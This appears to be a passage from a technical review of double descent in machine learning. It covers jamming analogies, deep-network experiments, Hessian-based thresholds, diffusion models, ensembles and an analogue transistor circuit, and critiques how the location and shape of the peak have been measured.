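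Weight decay also has to be much weaker than in the published simulations. At λ = 0.0001 the peak is 0.08 lower than in the limit, which is almost as much as the test error falls between the peak and a point 0.01 to its right. If the λ^(1/3) law holds, λ = 0.000001 would reduce this difference to about 0.02. Using several penalties and extrapolating to zero would be safer than relying on one. At each penalty, training should continue until doubling its length no longer changes the test error.

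The experiment should vary n at fixed d, plot the error against α and take the position of the threshold from theory, corrected for size. Fitting a power law to each side at distances of 0.01 to 0.04 from the threshold should give exponents of about 0.24 on the left and 0.85 on the right. The fits should be centred on the theoretical threshold, not the highest simulated point, because weight decay moves the maximum to the right. The fitted exponents differ from the values of 1/2 and 1 at the tip, so the fits have to be compared with the full theoretical curve over the same range.

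A network with output weights of both signs would provide a control. Erba and colleagues show that with at least d positive and d negative output weights, weight decay still penalises the nuclear norm, but S can have negative eigenvalues. Their equations then predict a divergence at α = 1/2. Averages could have heavy tails near that point, so the control would need to be run at several small penalties, with medians reported as well as means.

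The same procedure would work for the comparison proposed earlier between attention layers with linear outputs and those with the softmax. For two tokens and linear outputs, the peak should have the same shape as in the quadratic network but occur at a third of the value of α, because all three scores then constrain the fit.

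## Experiments on trained networks and analogue hardware

For the quadratic network, theory gives the position of the threshold, the height of the peak and the slopes on either side. No comparable theory exists for deep networks, so experimenters have to find these quantities by training many networks of different sizes.

### Jammed grains and the hinge loss

Some of the earliest measurements came from physicists who compared training to the packing of grains. Grains that repel each other only on contact have zero energy as long as there is room to keep them apart. Above a critical density, some of them must overlap, and the packing jams. Spigler and colleagues point out that the hinge loss on a training sample is likewise exactly zero once the network classifies the sample with enough margin. Adding samples or removing parameters eventually makes it impossible to classify every sample with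 that margin.

The analogy also predicts a range for u, the number of samples that remain unsatisfied when a network is only just too small. Each unsatisfied sample imposes one equation on the p parameters as its loss approaches zero, so a solution generally requires u ≤ p. The lower bound comes from the fact that training can stop at a positive loss only if no small change in the parameters reduces it. In ReLU networks, part of the loss curves downwards along about half of all directions in parameter space. Kinks in the network's output block a little under a quarter of all directions, and the unsatisfied samples must block the remaining downward-curving ones, which gives u ≥ p/4.

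The ratio u/p therefore drops abruptly from at least 1/4 to zero at the threshold. Spigler and colleagues saw this drop on both random data and digit images. Since u cannot exceed n, the threshold also lies at no more than four parameters per sample. The argument assumes properties of the loss that they checked only numerically, so it is not a proof. In least squares, u/p similarly drops from about 1 to zero, because every sample still has a small error just below p = n.

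In one experiment, networks with five hidden layers learned to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to ten numbers. Test error peaked at a different network size for each of three training set sizes, but the peaks lined up when network size was divided by the measured threshold for that training set. The peak disappeared when the lowest test error reached during training was used instead of the final one.

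### Exponents near the threshold

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* extends these measurements to 20 networks of each size, trained on 10,000 digit images for up to two million steps. It also gives an argument for how the network's output grows near the threshold. The difficulty of bringing the hinge loss to zero depends on the required margin relative to the typical size of the output. Suppose the number of parameters needed to fit the data rises linearly with this relative margin, starting from p* at a margin of zero. A network whose number of parameters p is slightly above p* can then reach only a relative margin proportional to p − p*, so its output has to grow in proportion to 1/(p − p*) to bring the loss to zero.

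The squared output should therefore follow a line of slope −2 on logarithmic axes, and the measurements agree with this "satisfyingly". However, p* was adjusted until the curves were straight, and the fitted exponent is sensitive to this choice. If the measured networks are 2 to 20 per cent larger than the threshold and the true exponent of the output is −1, placing p* one per cent too high gives a fitted exponent of about −0.8, and placing it one per cent too low gives about −1.2. Either error would also bend the curves near the threshold, but limited training time bends them there too.

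The paper calls fits "rather sloppy" when they estimate both an exponent and the location of a singularity. It is referring to two fits for networks far above the threshold, where the unknown location is a limiting value at infinite size. With the exponents left free, one fit gave −0.28 where theory predicts −1/4, and the other gave 2.5 instead of 2. The same difficulty applies to the peak, where the data cover a narrower range.

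A growing output also cannot explain a peak in the error rate by itself. In the paper's estimate, the extra error depends on the random differences between networks divided by the gradient of the output, and scaling up the output increases both in the same proportion. For the error rate to peak, the networks' outputs must therefore also differ more relative to their size.

### Deep double descent

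Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, brought the peak to the attention of deep-learning practitioners. This work preceded the study of tuned ridge penalties that Nakkiran wrote with other co-authors. It covers three kinds of network:

- ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, at widths up to the usual 64
- plain convolutional networks with five layers
- Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, with six layers each for reading and writing

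The image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Training lasted 4,000 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser or 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In many runs, a fixed share of the training labels, between 5 and 20 per cent, was replaced with random wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, ResNet18's test error only plateaued around the threshold, but the plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. On CIFAR-100, the test error peaked even with clean labels. More label noise, more samples and data augmentation all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks.

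Nakkiran and colleagues argue that label noise matters because it makes the data harder for the model to represent, not because it is random. They imagine replacing the random label errors with errors generated by a fixed rule that is too complicated for the network to distinguish from chance. An ideal classifier could undo the rule, but the network would show the same peak in test error. Random-feature theory supports this view, since the part of the signal that the features cannot express acts as label noise in that theory.

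Training longer can also take a network across the threshold. With 20 per cent label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. The error of medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data by the end, fell and then rose, while that of small networks only fell. Stopping training when test error was lowest usually removed the peak across model sizes, but not for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

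The evidence on weight decay is more limited. Double descent also occurred in convolutional networks trained with weight decay on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues further found double descent in test error when they varied the strength of the penalty for a fixed network, a result they describe as preliminary. Most of their experiments used no weight decay, so the peaks they report come mainly from unregularised training.

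In *Deep Double Descent*, Transformers trained to translate German into English or English into French also had a test loss that peaked at an intermediate model size, even without added label noise. For some sizes, a model trained on 18,000 sentence pairs had a higher test loss than one of the same size trained on 4,000.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how the loss of large language models changes with size, and suggests regularisation such as early stopping as a possible reason. Models in such studies usually see most of their text only about once, so their training loss stays far from zero. The theory would therefore predict no peak in these studies.

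*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and concludes that the phenomenon is not specific to deep learning. The resemblance makes a shared mechanism plausible but does not establish it, because peaks with different causes can look alike on a coarse plot, as the models above show.

### Why the threshold is hard to locate

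Noise, augmentation and training time all move the peak, so the parameter count alone does not determine its position. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches an average training error of at most ε. They propose that the test error behaves unusually when this complexity is close to the number of training samples, n. When it is much smaller or larger than n, they expect any change that increases it to reduce the test error.

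This definition correctly makes the threshold depend on the labels and the optimiser as well as the network, but its predictions are loose. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 without a principled way to choose it, and they do not specify the width of the critical region. Test error may rise or fall within that region, so the proposal indicates where a peak might occur but does not predict its shape.

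The loss function matters too. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* examines the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its small eigenvalues act like the small squared singular values in least squares. For the squared loss with K outputs, the rank of the Hessian at the end of training is at most the smaller of p and Kn. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue should therefore approach zero near p = Kn. Experiments on small networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on a compact version of the digit data, confirmed this. Averaged over five runs, the test loss peaked where the eigenvalue was smallest.

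For cross-entropy, the extension of the logistic loss to several classes, the same rank argument suggests a threshold at (K − 1)n, but the measured peak was near p = n. The paper's explanation is that the whole Hessian vanishes there, because the loss becomes flat once the network predicts every training label with near certainty.

Part of the peak in the test loss may reflect how far training had progressed at each network size. Near the threshold, the training loss reached zero to machine precision within 40,000 passes through the data, whereas in larger networks it was still above 0.00001 after up to 80,000. In double-precision arithmetic, a loss of exactly zero requires the correct class's score to lead by about 37, while a loss of 0.00001 on a sample requires a lead of only about 12. The networks near the threshold were therefore probably far more confident, and confident mistakes raise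 the test loss. The error rate had only a slight peak.

A generative model allows a test of the Kn rule at very large K. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the noise added to photographs of faces, which is how diffusion models learn to generate images. Each of the n images had d = 1,024 pixels, and the network saw it with m fixed samples of noise. The squared loss gives d equations for each of the nm noisy images, so the rule predicts a threshold at p = nmd. With 2,048 images and m = 8, this is about 17 million parameters.

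The measured peaks were close to the positions predicted from this count, and moved to larger networks as n and m increased. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold in general, because the targets are strongly correlated and convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions in the image.

### Single networks and ensembles

Averaging over initialisations lowers the peak in trained networks, as the random-feature calculations imply it should. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, averaging the outputs of 20 digit classifiers made the test error almost constant above the threshold. Averaging also helped convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which reached the threshold at 24 to 28 filters per layer. With 40 to 64 filters, single networks classified 67 to 72 per cent of test images correctly and ensembles about 80.5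 per cent, compared with about 77.5 per cent for the widest single networks.

In the most extreme test, Cheng and Spiegel (2026, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*) trained convolutional networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after replacing every label with a random one. Because the labels are random, no classifier can do better than give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. At width 14, where the peak lies, single networks had an average test loss of 8.659.

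The error rate on random test labels is 90 per cent for every classifier, so this peak consists entirely of misplaced confidence.

Cheng and Spiegel compared these networks with an approximate Bayesian average, which weights parameter settings by how well they fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand. To approximate it, they added noise to every training step and averaged the predictions of 80 snapshots from eight runs. At width 14, the average had a test loss of 2.303, which was 6.356 lower than that of the individual networks. They conclude that using one fitted network instead of a Bayesian average is a major contributor to the peak.

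The gap does not measure the benefit of averaging alone, because the Bayesian runs also include a penalty on the weights and constant noise, both of which can stop a network from fitting random labels. A single network that gave all classes equal probability would have the same loss of 2.303. Comparing single snapshots from these runs with ordinary trained networks would separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty and noise.

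Ordinary ensembles are a cleaner test of averaging. With random labels, averaging the probabilities of 16 SGD networks shrank the peak but did not remove it, as expected with so few networks. If each network confidently picked a class at random, none of the 16 would pick the recorded label in about 19 per cent of cases, and the ensemble's loss would be large in those cases. With 64 networks, the share would be 0.1 per cent. Networks trained on the same data are not fully independent, so the real ensemble should improve more slowly. In Cheng and Spiegel's experiment with 20 per cent label noise and 64 networks per width, the error rate fell steadily with width once they averaged at least 32 networks.

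*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly a single network's loss changes when a training image is altered slightly, for instance in colour. This sharpness also peaked near the interpolation threshold, and the peak was higher around wrongly labelled images.

Gamba and colleagues found that large networks predicted a wrong training label over a wide region around the image, while networks near the threshold fitted it sharply. In these networks, the fitted function therefore becomes smoother in the second descent, as it does in the curves that Belkin and colleagues passed through ten points. The result contradicts the common picture that very large models fit a wrong label with a narrow spike and leave the surrounding predictions intact.

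### An electronic network that trains itself

Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, looked for the peak in a circuit with no digital processor. The circuit has 32 adjustable transistors connected at 16 nodes. Two input voltages represent a point in the plane, and the difference between two output voltages is the score for one of two classes. Each transistor adjusts its own conductance by comparing its electrical state when the circuit's output is free with its state when the output is pushed towards the correct answer.

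The number of transistors is fixed, so the experiment varied the number of training points from 1 to 64, with 7 per cent of the labels flipped. The squared hinge loss on the test set peaked at five training points, or 6.4 parameters per point. The classification error again had no peak and rose steadily as the number of points fell. Near the peak in the loss, the output changed most sharply between the two classes, so the outputs for misclassified test points were often far on the wrong side.

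The peak appeared only with a modified training method called overclamping. In the standard method, the difference between the two electrical states shrinks along with the error, until imperfections in the components swamp it. Overclamping keeps the difference constant and shortens the adjustment time instead. Without it, the training error was more than 2,000 times higher. Imprecise hardware thus removes the peak much as early stopping does, by preventing an accurate fit.

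The circuit's peak is far from the 1/2 parameter per point that Cover's theorem gives for random labels in many dimensions. To find out why, Dillavou and colleagues simulated small networks with a fixed first layer. The simulated peak was at about two parameters per point with two inputs, as in the circuit, and at 1/2 with 16 inputs, so the low input dimension explains part of the shift. They attribute another factor of two to the lack of negative conductances and the rest to the conductances' limited range, but did not test either explanation separately.

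Simulated networks with seven or eight parameters best matched the shape of the circuit's test-error curve. The agreement in height is not independent evidence, because the researchers chose the ridge penalty in the simulations to reproduce that height.

### Can these experiments show whether the peak is symmetric?

The circuit experiment has too few measurements near the peak to answer this. Neighbouring sample sizes of six, five and four correspond to 5.3, 6.4 and 8 parameters per training point, and the paper gives the position of the peak as both 6.4 and 5.3. Only four sample sizes lie on the overparameterised side. The smallest of these pose another problem, because if the classes are equally common, half of all training sets with two points contain only one class, and the circuit can fit those with a constant output.

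Experiments that vary the width of a network have a similar limitation. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so going from width 14 to 15 adds about 15 per cent more parameters. Cheng and Spiegel used widths of 10, 14 and 20 around their peak, or about 0.8, 1.5 and 3.1 parameters per image. In the quadratic network with the identity target, most of the steep drop on the left occurs within about 3 per cent of the threshold. Their widths are too far apart to show such a drop.

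The runs also share the same images and labels, so the spread between them does not include variation from the choice of training data. In the additional experiment with random forests, the two sides of the peak are not comparable, because the left side adds leaves to a single tree and the right side adds more trees.

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* comes closest to resolving one side of the peak, using networks trained on digits. However, it fits a power law to the size of the network's output rather than to the test error, and only above the threshold. These papers have no matching fit below the threshold, so their word "cusp" describes how the peak looks on a plot.

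The diffusion experiments do show a clear difference between the two sides, though on a larger scale. After the peak, the test loss of the networks trained on faces levelled off above its minimum from before the peak. Urfin and colleagues explain this with a random-feature model. As the model grows, it gets better at removing noise from the training images in particular, and its average prediction for new images moves further from the correct one. This bias keeps growing after the peak, even though the variance falls.

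In the random-feature model, the test loss starts to rise when the number of features reaches n and peaks at nm, so the left side of the peak gets longer on a logarithmic axis as m increases. With m = 1, the problem is ordinary regression, and the loss after the peak falls below its earlier minimum. The asymmetry thus comes from training on each image many times with different noise, and does not depend on the slopes at the tip. Early stopping removed the peak in the test loss of the face networks, but a separate measure of the quality of the generated images still peaked.

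The tip of the peak would be easier to measure with a fixed network and a varying number of samples. For the network of width 14, adding or removing 500 images changes the number of parameters per image by only about one per cent. Each sample size would need several independent training sets. With cross-entropy and hard labels, the test loss may never settle, so the squared or hinge loss would be better.
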